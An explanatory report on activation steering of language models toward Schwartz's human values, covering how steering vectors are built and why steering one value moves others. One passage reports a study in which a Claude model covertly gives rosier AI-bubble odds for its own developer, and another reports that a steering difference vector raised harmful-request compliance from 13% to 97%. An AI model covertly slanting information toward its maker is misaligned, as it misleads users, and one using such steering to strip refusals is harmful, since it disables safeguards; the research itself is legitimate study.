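# Steering a language model toward one value without moving the others: value leakage and activation steering

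## What activation steering, Schwartz's values and value leakage are

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers it computes as it writes, without retraining it. Researchers have used it to make models more truthful, to give them a chosen character, and more recently to make their answers favour a particular human value, such as security or achievement. Steering toward one value often unintentionally strengthens others.

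Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing*, saw this happen in LLaMA-3-8B, an open model from Meta with about eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). They steered it toward achievement, meaning personal success by society's standards, and gave it questions about everyday dilemmas. One question was whether Hannah should work toward a partnership at her firm instead of making a career change that excites her. Another language model judged whether each answer put achievement first, and answers that weighed both sides did not count. Steering raised the share of answers that put achievement first from 6% to 28%, but it also raised the model's scores on power and on stimulation, the value of novelty and excitement.

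### Inside the model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a list of numbers, usually several thousand long, called the residual stream. The model's layers update this list in sequence, each computing something from it and adding the result back in. The model then uses the final list to compute how likely each possible next token is. The numbers in the list at a given layer are the model's activations at that layer.

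A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so that the list belonging to "she" can take in something about the Hannah of an earlier sentence. The feed-forward part works on each token separately and consists of thousands of small units, the neurons. A neuron computes a single number from the residual stream, its own activation, and uses that number to scale a fixed direction which it then adds to the stream. For a layer with N neurons the feed-forward output is

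F = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + m_N v_N

where m is a neuron's activation on the current token and v is its fixed direction. Yang and colleagues, like others in the field, call v a "value vector". The word has its computing sense there and nothing to do with human values, so the name neuron output vector is safer.

A list of several thousand numbers is also a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. A direction in that space is a pattern of change across the list, in which some numbers go up, some go down and some stay the same. Steering rests on the hypothesis that models represent many concepts, at least approximately, as directions, which Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) call the linear representation hypothesis in *Steering Geometry*. If it holds for achievement, then moving the residual stream along the achievement direction should give achievement more weight in what the model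 writes next.

The intervention itself is one addition:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at some layer, v is now the steering vector, and α is the steering strength. Suppose the stream held only three numbers, (2, 0, −1), and the steering vector were (0.5, −0.5, 0). At strength 2, the stream becomes (3, −1, −1). Later layers process the new numbers as usual, and nothing in them marks which part was added. Steering doesn't change the weights, so the model returns to its old behaviour as soon as the addition stops. Unlike this one, a real steering vector generally shifts nearly every number in the stream, which is one reason to suspect it has side effects.

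Abootorabi and colleagues trace activation steering to two lines of work from 2023, "activation engineering" by Alexander Turner and colleagues and "representation engineering" by Andy Zou and colleagues. Also in 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues used a related intervention to make a model's answers more truthful. In 2024, Nina Rimsky and colleagues published contrastive activation addition (CAA), which gets its vector by averaging the difference in activations between examples that show a behaviour and examples that do not. In 2025, Haoran Jin and colleagues applied steering to human values with controlled value vector activation (ConVA), the method used in the achievement case above. For most of this period, researchers checked whether steering had changed the target behaviour and paid much less attention to its other effects.

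Steering requires access to a model's internals, so nearly all of this work uses open models, most of them fairly small. Yang and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. It is not known how far their findings apply to the largest commercial systems.

### Schwartz's ten values

Achievement, power and stimulation are three of the ten basic values in a theory that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz set out in 1992. His *Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, differ in importance, and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Because values are goals, they differ from attitudes and norms, which usually concern particular actions or objects. Each value has a different motivation behind it. Schwartz derives the ten from three things that every human life has to deal with: bodily needs, the demands of coordinating with other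 people, and the survival and welfare of groups.

| Value | What it means | Higher-order group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Self-enhancement |
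| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Conservation |
| Conformity | Holding back from what would upset others or break social rules | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of the people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
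| Universalism | Tolerance, and care for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence |

The rows list the values in clockwise order around a circle. Openness to change is at the top, self-enhancement on the right, conservation at the bottom and self-transcendence on the left. The circle closes with universalism next to self-direction. Conformity and tradition share one wedge. Tradition is on the outer edge because it conflicts more strongly than conformity with the values on the opposite side (Schwartz, 2022).

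On the circle, openness to change (independence and new experience) sits opposite conservation (order, self-restraint and keeping things as they are), and self-enhancement (pursuing one's own interests) sits opposite self-transcendence (concern for the interests of others). Values have more similar motivations the closer together they are, and conflict more as the distance between them grows. Schwartz explains this pattern by the consequences of acting on a value. Someone who seeks personal success tends to strengthen their social position and authority, so achievement is compatible with power. That person is also likely to have less to give to others who need help, so achievement conflicts with benevolence.

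Hedonism belongs partly to openness and partly to self-enhancement. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, note that it was closer to openness in about two thirds of samples. How a researcher classifies hedonism therefore affects how much of a steering effect counts as staying within the target value's group. If steering toward achievement, a self-enhancement value, also raises hedonism, that increase counts as staying within the group only if the researcher classifies hedonism as self-enhancement.

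By the time of Schwartz's overview, a good deal of survey evidence from samples in 67 nations supported the circle. But the circle is less exact than a diagram suggests. Schwartz and colleagues stress that the values form a continuum, as colours do, with fuzzy boundaries between neighbours. The distances around the circle may also be unequal, so the value directly opposite another is not necessarily the one that conflicts with it most.

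The side effects in LLaMA-3-8B look less random on this map. Power is next to achievement. Stimulation is two places away in the other direction, past hedonism and in a different group, so its rise is more surprising, though it is far from opposed to achievement. This explanation assumes that a theory of human motivation can help explain a language model's activations. That assumption needs to be tested, because the way researchers build a steering vector doesn't guarantee it.

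Some studies use a longer list. In their 2012 paper, Schwartz and colleagues divided the same circle into 19 narrower values and tested the division on 6,059 people in ten countries. They split power, for example, into dominance over people and control of resources, and security into personal and societal security. They also added face (protecting one's public image), between power and security, and humility, between conservation and self-transcendence. Researchers who analyse text often add a twentieth value, universalism: objectivity, the pursuit of truth and an unbiased view of the world. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2023) uses the list of 20 as headings for 54 more specific values. Crowdworkers labelled the dataset's 9,324 arguments with these values, three workers to each argument. Abootorabi and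 colleagues built most of their steering data from this dataset.

The choice of list affects which changes count as side effects. Suppose steering a model toward dominance also makes it favor wealth more. This is a side effect on the list of 20, where dominance and wealth are separate values, but the list of ten groups both under power, so there appears to be no side effect.

### When the other values move

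Yang and colleagues coined the term "value leakage" for an unintended rise in a non-target value caused by steering toward the target value. They compare each value's score in the steered model with its score in the unsteered one and count only increases, so even an unwelcome fall in a non-target value is not leakage. "Spillover" is a broader term for any change in a non-target value, up or down, wanted or not.

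In *Value Portrait* (2025), steering OpenAI's GPT-4o toward power raised its achievement score by 0.49 and lowered its universalism score by 1.10. This steering presumably worked through prompts, since outside researchers have no access to GPT-4o's activations. Both changes are spillover, but only the rise in achievement could be leakage. The value circle predicts both changes, since achievement sits beside power and universalism belongs to the group opposite it. The definition leaves open whether such changes are faults, because "unintended" depends on what the person doing the steering wanted.

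On Schwartz's account, a person's values matter by their rank relative to one another, so if one moves up the order, another must move down. Yang and colleagues instead ask the model a separate set of 100 questions for each value and score each set on its own, so all ten scores can rise together. A model that became more willing to take sides, instead of listing pros and cons, might well show a general rise.

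"Value leakage" also has a second meaning, unrelated to steering. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) uses it for cases where a model's own values covertly shape the information it gives. In one of the paper's tests, a user considering investing in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to pop. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gives a lower probability when the company is Anthropic than when it is OpenAI, and mostly does not disclose the influence. Nobody has steered the model in this test, so there is no target value for effects to leak from. The rest of this report uses the term only in the steering sense.

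Steering can also damage abilities that have nothing to do with values. The added vector changes the residual stream, which the model also uses for grammar, facts and reasoning, so a large enough push will spoil the text. *Model vs. User* (2026), which steers models over multi-turn conversations, tested a range of steering strengths and found weak effects at the low end and increasingly degraded text as the strength went up. Yang and colleagues measured subtler damage by giving their steered models MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and averaging the results over all ten target values. How much CAA lowered the score depended on the model. LLaMA-3-8B fell from 65.7% to 65.0%, while Qwen2.5-7B, an open model of similar size from Alibaba, fell from 72.6% to 65.7%.

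Steering a model toward a value should shift that value, leave other values unchanged, and preserve the model's ability. A result on one of these goals means little without the other two. At a steering strength of zero, other values and ability are unaffected, but the target does not move. A very large push may shift the target but make the model's text unreadable. In LLaMA-3-8B, ConVA raised achievement by 22 percentage points with no loss of fluency, and it lowered MMLU scores by an average of 1.6 points over the ten values. It was weakest at leaving other values unchanged, which led Yang and colleagues to try rescaling a small share of the model's neurons instead of adding a vector.

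## How a steering vector for one value is built and applied

A steering vector for a value is built from a set of short texts, some expressing the value and some opposing it. Turning these texts into a direction takes little compute. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), who introduced ConVA in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, needed about 20 minutes or less per value on one consumer graphics card. Choosing the texts, layers and strength takes more care.

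### Writing the contrast pairs

The earliest version of the method used a single pair of prompts. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner and colleagues took one prompt for the property they wanted, such as love, and one for its opposite, such as hate, and subtracted the second prompt's activations from the first's. The resulting vector also reflects every other difference between the two prompts.

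*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (CAA; Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) used hundreds of pairs instead. Panickssery also published as Nina Rimsky. Both texts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other ends with the letter of the other answer. One question asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang. Option A is to consent and option B is to refuse, so the two texts differ by a single token.

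For several of their behaviours, such as sycophancy, Panickssery and colleagues could use existing question sets. Jin and colleagues found nothing comparable for human values and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write the texts. Simply asking for 100 sentences that promote a value and 100 that resist it can produce two sets that also differ in topic. For security, 22 of the 25 most frequent words on each side, leaving out common function words, were not on the other side's list. Frequent words included "online", "digital" and "financial" in the texts in favour of security, and "social", "individual" and "policies" in those against it. A vector built from these texts would point partly toward computers and money.

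To control the context, they first had GPT-4o write 100 varied texts in favour of the value, 25 for each combination of first or third person with statement or question. It then wrote a counterpart to each text in which the person acts the opposite way, keeping the setting and sentence structure as close to the original as possible. The counterpart also had to justify the person's behaviour instead of hinting that it was wrong, which presumably keeps the vector from picking up approval and disapproval. The number of one-sided words for security fell from 22 to 8, and "financial" now appeared on both sides. The words that still differed included "safe" and "secure" on one side and "freely" and "unpredictability" on the other. The last two sound a lot like self-direction and stimulation, so these pairs hold the topic steady but may not isolate the value.

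This produces 100 pairs per value. Three people checked ten random pairs for each of the ten values, 200 texts in all, and judged 98%, 99% and 95% of the texts suitable. They checked whether each text matched the value or its opposite, which is easier than checking whether the two texts in a pair differ only in that value. In Llama-2-7b-chat, vectors from the controlled pairs steered better than vectors from the naive texts.

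One hundred pairs may not be enough for every value, although Jin and colleagues consider them sufficient for all the values they tested. When they used only 80% of the data on Qwen2.5-14B, the control success rate (the share of answers that a judge model classifies as putting the target value first) fell by about 13% to 40% for achievement and power, though it held up for hedonism and stimulation. The directions for achievement and power had probably not stabilized at 100 pairs, since removing a fifth of the pairs lowered the rate that much.

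### From activations to a direction

Next, the researcher runs the model on every text and records the residual stream activations at a given layer. The researcher also has to choose which tokens to read them from. Panickssery and colleagues use the answer letter. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) uses the last token of each text. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) average the activations over all the tokens of an answer.

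Han and colleagues tested how the choice of tokens affects steering, using a questionnaire by Schwartz on which the model rates itself on a six-point scale. In Llama-3.1-8B, a vector averaged over whole answers raised the target value's score by 1.42 points, while vectors from only the first, middle or last five tokens lowered it. In Qwen2.5-7B, a vector from the first five tokens raised the score by 2.10 points, compared with 2.43 for the whole answer.

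CAA then takes the average difference over the n pairs:

v = (1/n) × [(a₁⁺ − a₁⁻) + (a₂⁺ − a₂⁻) + … + (aₙ⁺ − aₙ⁻)]

Here a⁺ is the activation for the text that shows the behaviour and a⁻ the activation for its partner. Subtraction removes whatever the two texts share, and averaging shrinks differences that vary from pair to pair. Suppose the stream held two numbers and two pairs gave the differences (1.0, 0.4) and (0.6, −0.4). The average is (0.8, 0) because the differences in the second number have opposite signs and cancel. A difference that recurs in most pairs doesn't cancel, which is why the digital theme in the naive security texts was a problem. The answer letters in CAA can cause the same problem. Panickssery and colleagues could always tell from the activations whether a text ended in A or B, so the letter cancels out of the vector only if the desired answer is A about as often as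 B.

ConVA gets its direction from a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the activations whether a text expresses the value:

P(e) = sigmoid(w·e + b)

Here, e is the residual stream, written h in the earlier formula. The probe multiplies each number in e by a weight from the list w, then adds the results and a constant b to get a score. The sigmoid function turns this score into a probability. Training adjusts w and b until the probability is high for texts that express the value and low for their counterparts. The score rises fastest in the direction of w, so ConVA divides w by its length, ‖w‖, to get a steering vector of length 1, v = w/‖w‖.

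Researchers can inspect a vector by passing it through the model's output step to see which words it makes more likely. In LLaMA-3-8B, Jin and colleagues got "perseverance" and "Congratulations" for achievement, "indulge" and "treats" for hedonism, and "politician" and mostly fragments for power. These vectors came from layer 31, which ConVA does not steer, so the words are only indirect evidence about the vectors ConVA uses.

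A probe that classifies well does not always give a good steering vector. Han and colleagues trained probes on the same activations they used to compute mean differences. The probes had an F1 score of about 0.95 out of 1, but their weights steered less effectively than the mean differences did. In Qwen2.5-7B, using vectors from the model's uninstructed answers, the probe direction raised the target value by 1.72 points and the mean difference raised it by 2.41. The gap in Llama-3.1-8B was similar, 0.88 against 1.45. A probe only has to find a feature that reliably separates two sets of texts, and the model may make little use of that feature when it writes. However, Han and colleagues set the multiplier to 5 for every vector and mention no correction for the vectors' lengths, so some vectors may have pushed harder than others. This could also have affected their comparison of token positions.

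### Choosing layers

Most researchers steer the model's middle layers. Probes classify poorly in the early layers, which suggests that the residual stream doesn't yet hold much information about values. Similarly, Panickssery and colleagues found that activations for the two kinds of answer in their behaviours began to form separate clusters about a third of the way through the model. For refusal in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the separation appeared suddenly at layer 10 of 32.

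Probes can still detect the value in the last layers, but Jin and colleagues found that steering the final five tends to make the text less fluent. They suspect that these layers are arranging output words and no longer processing the value, so steering them interferes with the wording. They therefore steer every layer where the probe is more than 90% accurate on test data, except the last five. Yang and colleagues followed similar reasoning and chose layers 11 to 26 in LLaMA-3-8B, 9 to 24 in Qwen2.5-7B and 11 to 30 in LLaMA-2-13B.

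CAA steers a single layer. To choose it, Panickssery and colleagues tested every layer on 50 held-out questions per behaviour. The best layers were 13 and those near it in the 7-billion-parameter model, and usually 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. When they added the layer 13 vector at other layers of the smaller model, its effect dropped steeply around layer 17. They suggest that by then the model may already have used the relevant information. If that holds for values too, steering at the later layers in the ranges above may add little to the target value while still disturbing the text. But Jin and colleagues report that steering several layers consistently worked better than steering one.

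The preference for middle layers may not extend to very small models. For each value, Han and colleagues picked the layer that gave the highest average questionnaire score over a range of steering strengths. The chosen layers all fell between 11 and 14 in Llama-3.1-8B but were scattered from 0 to 27 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

### Choosing the strength

With CAA, the researcher picks one multiplier and adds the same scaled vector at every token. Panickssery and colleagues tried a wide range of multipliers, then narrowed it because both human readers and GPT-4 judged the text to be worse at large multipliers. Han and colleagues chose the largest multiplier that lowered the model's score on the MMLU exam by less than five points, which was 4 for Qwen2.5-7B.

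The multipliers in different papers are not comparable. Yang and colleagues used CAA multipliers from 0.05 for hedonism to 0.30 for power and self-direction in LLaMA-3-8B, while Panickssery and colleagues mostly used 1. The size of the change to the activations depends on the vector's length as well as the multiplier, and its effect depends on how many layers it is applied to.

ConVA works out the push afresh for each token. The researcher sets a threshold P₀, and the method moves the activations just far enough for the probe to report that probability:

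ε = (logit(P₀) − w·e − b) / ‖w‖

The logit function, logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), undoes the sigmoid and turns a probability back into a score. The numerator is therefore the score needed to reach P₀ minus the current score. Moving a distance ε along v raises the score by ε‖w‖, so dividing by ‖w‖ gives the distance needed. If the probability is already at or above P₀, ConVA adds nothing.

Take a stream of two numbers with w = (3, 4), b = 0, e = (0.2, −0.3) and P₀ = 0.9. The length of w is 5, so v = (0.6, 0.8). The current score is w·e = 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, which is a probability of about 0.35. The required score is logit(0.9), about 2.20. This gives

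ε = (2.20 + 0.6)/5 ≈ 0.56

and the stream moves to about (0.54, 0.15), where the score is 2.20 and the probability 0.9. With e = (1, 0) the score would already be 3, a probability of 0.95, and the push would be zero.

This is the smallest push that raises the probe's score to the threshold. The score rises steadily along v, so a shorter push in that direction would leave it below the threshold. A push in any other direction would have to be longer, because a push of a given length raises the score most when it points along w. In the example, changing only the first number would take a push of 0.93, and changing only the second would take 0.70.

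"Smallest" here refers only to distance at one token and one layer, and a short push can still move other values. ConVA steers its layers in sequence, so each probe measures a residual stream that earlier pushes have already changed, and pushes across a dozen or more layers can add up. A probe probability of 0.9 also does not mean that nine in ten answers will favour the value, because the probe scores the model's activations rather than its behaviour.

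The researcher also still has to choose a strength when using the formula. For Llama-2-7b-chat, Jin and colleagues set P₀ separately for each value, from 0.88 for conformity to 0.975 for security, so the score has to reach 1.99 for conformity and 3.66 for security. They describe a rule that would allow P₀ to be 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, but only one of their ten thresholds fits it, so they probably tuned the rest by hand.

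Tuning a method on the same questions used to test it makes it look better than it is. Han and colleagues' questionnaire results have this weakness because they chose layers and multipliers on that questionnaire, though they also tested on other material. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) fixes the direction, layer, position and strength before testing begins. It also tests random vectors of the same length as the steering vector. This is a useful control because adding any large enough vector changes what a model writes, and a steering vector should have an effect that a random one does not.

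### Generating an answer

As the model generates text, added code changes its activations. CAA adds its vector at every token after the user's prompt, whereas ConVA steers every token position, including those in the prompt. ConVA also has a gate, a separate classifier that turns steering off when a question is unrelated to the value.

Jin and colleagues give an example with tradition as the target value. The model is asked whether to celebrate traditional holidays even if it means neglecting more personal or modern celebrations. Without steering, it gives pros and cons. With CAA, it recommends the traditional holidays but twice misspells "holidays" as "holays". With ConVA, it makes a similar recommendation without the errors.

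They chose this example to show off their method, but ConVA also did better in their user study on Llama-2-7b-chat. Three people rated 100 answers from each method. Depending on the rater, 79% to 87% of the ConVA answers matched the intended value, compared with 47% to 52% for CAA.

Yang and colleagues found instead that CAA strengthened the target values more consistently than ConVA did in LLaMA-3-8B. Tuning may explain part of the disagreement. They mostly varied CAA's multiplier from model to model but kept each value's ConVA threshold the same in all three models. CAA and ConVA also differ in how they find the direction, how many layers they steer and how they set the strength, so neither comparison can show which of these choices is responsible.

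### The model's own answers or instructed ones

The model itself can also generate the texts used to build a steering vector. It can answer questions either with no instruction about values or under a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) to hold a value. Han and colleagues, in a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, built vectors from both kinds of value expression, which they call intrinsic and prompted, respectively.

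The vectors are built from 26,334 opening messages from real conversations with chatbots, all related to Schwartz's values. The model answered each message twice, once with an empty system prompt and once with a system prompt drawn at random from 500 that described the target value. GPT-4o-mini then sorted each set of answers into those that expressed the value and those that didn't. On a sample of 300, it agreed with human annotators 91.5% of the time. The intrinsic vector is the difference between the two groups' average activations when the system prompt was empty. The prompted vector is the same difference, calculated from the answers given with a prompt describing the value.

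The two vectors for a value overlap, so Han and colleagues also subtracted from each vector the part that lies along the other to see what was unique to each. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B in English. The first two rows are averages over the ten values.

| Measure | Intrinsic | Prompted | Intrinsic, overlap removed | Prompted, overlap removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in target value, six-point questionnaire | 1.86 | 2.44 | 0.23 | 1.31 |
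| Rise in target value, free-form answers scored 0 to 10 | 1.03 | 1.12 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Share of two-word sequences that are distinct | 0.362 | 0.342 | 0.402 | 0.203 |
| The same, adjusted for length of text | 0.298 | 0.298 | 0.345 | 0.182 |

Han and colleagues conclude that prompted vectors steer more strongly. The advantage is clear on the questionnaire but small when the model writes freely, which is closer to how people use it. The advantage also depends on the multiplier. On the English questionnaire, the prompted vector raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by 1.73 points at a multiplier of 2, compared with 1.22 for the other vector. At a multiplier of 4, the prompted vector raised it by 1.02 points and the other vector by 1.54.

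The prompted vector seems to capture some obedience that the intrinsic vector doesn't. When a model is told to express a value and does so, its answer also follows an instruction, so the vector may well pick up both. For each of ten values, Han and colleagues subtracted the intrinsic vector from the prompted one and found that the differences pointed in broadly similar directions. They then added the average difference to models that had received harmful requests along with system prompts telling them to comply. On AdvBench, a standard set of such requests, the attack success rate in Llama-3.1-8B rose from 13.3% to 97.2%. They added only this difference, not a complete value vector, so steering toward benevolence with a prompted vector might not have the same effect. But someone who builds a vector from instructed answers has reason to test whether it also weakens the model's refusals.

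The intrinsic vector has a somewhat weaker effect than the prompted one but gives more varied language. After steering toward achievement, frequent words included "work" and "project" with the intrinsic vector, and "achievement" and "goals" with the prompted one. The difference in variety is large when the overlap between the two vectors is removed, but the full vectors differ only slightly in the table, and not at all once the measure adjusts for length.

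Some of that variety may come from the context problem that Jin and colleagues set out to fix. Han and colleagues sorted unpaired answers to different questions. In their example for achievement, the answer that expresses the value is about how to get a higher salary, and the one that doesn't is about how to stop measuring one's worth by productivity. If answers that express achievement tend to be about jobs, the vector will include some of that subject matter, however many answers are averaged. Words like "work" and "project" could then reflect either a richer way of expressing achievement or just a push toward talking about work. Matched pairs of the model's own answers would help distinguish the two.

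## Why steering one value moves others

Adding a steering vector to the residual stream also adds anything the vector contains besides the target value. The effect on a second value depends largely on the angle between the two values' directions. At least for a probe, simple algebra gives the size of this effect.

### How far one push moves a second probe

Suppose a researcher has trained a probe for a non-target value at the layer where ConVA steers. Its score is w₂·e + b₂. ConVA replaces the activations e with e + εv, so the new score is

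w₂·(e + εv) + b₂ = (w₂·e + b₂) + ε(w₂·v)

The part in the first bracket is the old score, and ε(w₂·v) is the change. Since v has length 1, w₂·v equals the length of w₂ times the cosine of the angle between the two directions:

change in second score = ε · ‖w₂‖ · cos(v, w₂)

The cosine is 1 when two directions are the same, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite.

If the push is 0.56, as in the earlier worked example, ‖w₂‖ is 5 and the cosine is 0.4, the second score rises by 0.56 × 5 × 0.4 = 1.12. If the second probe started at a probability of 30%, its score rises from −0.85 to 0.27, which is a probability of about 57%. With a cosine of −0.4 the probability would fall to about 12%, and with a cosine of zero it would stay at 30%.

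In that example, the target's probe also had weights of length 5. Its score rose by 2.80, and the second score rose by 40% of that. When two probes have weights of equal length, the cosine between them equals the second score's rise as a fraction of the target's. The same formula works for CAA if you replace ε with the multiplier times the vector's length.

Changing the steering strength changes the spillover and the effect on the target in the same proportion. A push of 1.12 would take the second probe from 30% to about 80%. On this account, only changing the angle can reduce the spillover relative to the effect on the target.

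The formula is exact, but it covers one probe at one layer immediately after the push. It leaves out what later layers do with the new activations and how the model's answer changes.

A cosine of 0.4 between the vectors for two values is also too large to be chance. The residual stream of Llama-2-7B has 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero.

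### Where the overlap comes from

One possible cause is the contrast pairs. If the texts in favour of achievement and the texts in favour of tradition are both more decisive than their counterparts, both vectors will contain some decisiveness. Suppose each vector has a shared part of length s and a part of its own of length p, and all these parts are perpendicular to one another. The cosine between the two vectors is then

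cos = s² / (s² + p²)

The cosine similarity between two steering vectors is 0.5 if the part they share is as long as the part unique to each, and 0.8 if it is twice as long. The shared part comes from the dataset, so better pairs should remove it.

The values may also be related in meaning. A text about winning a promotion expresses achievement and usually some power too, and removing all of the power would make it a poorer example of achievement. But related meanings can't explain every overlap. In Llama-2-7b-chat, Jin and colleagues found similar vectors for security and self-direction, which belong to opposing groups in Schwartz's theory.

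A third possibility is that the model uses one direction or one neuron for several concepts. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, so a model that represents more concepts than that has to let some of them overlap, even if they are unrelated. A neuron has only one output vector, so if it activates for both ambition and risk-taking, strengthening it strengthens both. Yang and colleagues attribute value leakage to entanglement between values, but their evidence is that scores rose together, which the other causes would also produce. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) lists entangled features as a possible reason for side effects but does not test it.

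Finally, later layers can mix what was separate at the steered layer. Suppose the stream holds two numbers, the first for achievement and the second for power, so the two directions are perpendicular. A neuron in a later layer activates only when the first number exceeds 1, and it adds the excess to the second number. If the stream starts at (0.5, 0), a push of 0.4 along the achievement direction gives (0.9, 0), so the neuron stays inactive and power doesn't change. A push of 1 gives (1.5, 0), which the neuron turns into (1.5, 0.5). Power rises even though the cosine between the two directions is zero, but only when the push exceeds 0.5.

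Another hypothesis, suggested by Braun, is that large pushes can move activations outside the range seen in training, so that later layers have to process inputs they were not trained to handle.

The causes need different remedies. If the pairs are the cause, new pairs should separate the vectors, and steering with those vectors should move one value at a time. If later layers are the cause, the other values would still move even if the vectors separated completely.

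### Pairs that leave one value out

In *VIAS* (value-isolating activation steering), Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026) tested whether new pairs solve the problem. They were interested in companies whose AI agents have to follow a code of conduct, so they used 21 organisational values, such as integrity, privacy, innovation and teamwork, instead of Schwartz's ten. Their scenarios come from PROTECT, a dataset of workplace situations labelled with the relevant values. In one, a manager wants to let an intern build an algorithm with sensitive customer data and is considering not consulting the privacy team. The relevant values are privacy, compliance, integrity and innovation.

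Researchers usually build pairs for such scenarios by having the model write two responses, one with a system prompt to uphold all the relevant values and one with a prompt to violate them. The vector for privacy is the average difference over the privacy scenarios where a judge model agrees that one response complies with privacy and the other violates it. But the same pair can also go into the vectors for compliance, integrity and innovation.

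These vectors were almost identical. The mean cosine between the vectors for two different values was between 0.91 and 0.94 in Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini (a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters). Each vector also had a cosine of 0.89 to 0.99 with the general direction from violating to complying. In the simple model above, a cosine of 0.94 means that the shared part is about four times as long as each value's own part. A company that used such a vector to steer toward innovation would mostly be steering toward compliance in general.

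Reusing the same pairs explains only part of this. Mittal and colleagues also had a model write 50 new scenarios for each value, each centred on that value alone, and again collected complying and violating responses. They report that the vectors built from these responses also line up with the general direction. Presumably, instructions to violate different values produce much the same kind of answer.

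For each training scenario with at least two relevant values, VIAS targets one value and uses two system prompts. The first tells the model to uphold all the values, and the second is identical except that it omits the target, so the model is never told to violate a value. If the target were innovation in the scenario about the intern, the second prompt would list only privacy, compliance and integrity.

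The judge then keeps only pairs in which the first response complies with the target value, the second does not, and both comply with at least half of the other values. Of roughly 2,965 candidate pairs per model, 384 passed for Qwen, 753 for Phi and 803 for Mistral. Qwen's total averages about 18 pairs per value, with fewer for the rarer values. Two responses can differ on several other values and still pass the filter. Mittal and colleagues also acknowledge that omitting one value from the prompt may change how the model handles the rest.

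The new pairs greatly reduced the overlap, though much less in Phi:

| Model | Mean absolute cosine, ordinary pairs | Mean absolute cosine, VIAS pairs | Effective rank, ordinary pairs | Effective rank, VIAS pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.938 | 0.093 | 1.13 | 16.53 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.911 | 0.099 | 1.19 | 16.06 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.940 | 0.453 | 1.12 | 3.57 |

The absolute cosine ignores the sign. In Phi, the mean signed cosine between VIAS vectors was only 0.046, because large positive and negative cosines cancelled out. Steering with one of those vectors could push some values up and others down by similar amounts.

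Effective rank estimates how many different directions a set of vectors covers. Mittal and colleagues put the cosines between all 21 vectors in a square table G and calculate

r = (tr G)² / tr(G²)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal. Each vector has a cosine of 1 with itself, so tr G is 21. The denominator works out as the sum of all the squared cosines in the table, and the formula simplifies to

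r = 21 / (1 + 20q)

where q is the average squared cosine between different vectors. If all the vectors point the same way, q is 1 and the effective rank is 1. If they are all perpendicular, q is 0 and the effective rank is 21. For the ordinary pairs in Qwen, q is about 0.88, which gives 1.13, so 21 vectors were doing little more than the work of one. The VIAS vectors were spread over the equivalent of 16 or 17 directions.

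Since the scenarios and values stayed the same, most of the original overlap must have come from how the pairs were built. It is less certain that each new vector isolates its value, because some of the drop in cosine could be noise. An average over a few noisy differences can vary a lot by chance, and random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. The number of pairs alone doesn't explain the pattern, since Mistral had the most pairs and about as little overlap as Qwen, but Mittal and colleagues did not run a comparison with equal numbers of pairs.

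### Separate vectors, little separate control

Mittal and colleagues then checked whether steering with one value's vector moved that value more than the others. They used 16 of the single-value scenarios for each value, with no values in the prompt, and calculated

selectivity = mean change in the target value / mean absolute change in the other values

where the changes are in the rate at which the judge found compliance. A ratio of 3 would mean that the target rose three times as much as the other values typically moved in either direction. A ratio below 1 means that the others moved more than the target rose.

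The ratio was −0.53 for Qwen, −0.14 for Mistral and 0.45 for Phi. In Qwen and Mistral, steering toward a value made the model comply with it less on average.

If compliance followed the scores, the linear account would predict a ratio of about 11 in Qwen, where the mean absolute cosine is 0.093, and about 2 in Phi, where it is 0.453. Compliance doesn't follow the scores that closely, but the prediction still has the wrong sign for two models and ranks all three in the wrong order. Phi's vectors overlapped the most, yet it had the best selectivity.

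The exact ratios may not be reliable. With 16 scenarios, one changed verdict moves a value's compliance rate by about six percentage points. The denominator counts movement in either direction, so chance alone would keep it above zero. This biases the ratio toward zero but can't make it negative. The models also complied with most values before steering, so compliance had more room to fall than to rise.

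Steering strength may also have contributed. The ratio for Mistral comes from a multiplier of 12. Without steering, Mistral complied with every relevant value in 63.9% of scenarios. Steering at that multiplier with a vector averaged over all the values cut this to 36.4%. The test could therefore have been measuring damage to the answers as well as leakage, although the vectors for single values may differ in length from the averaged one, so their effects are not strictly comparable.

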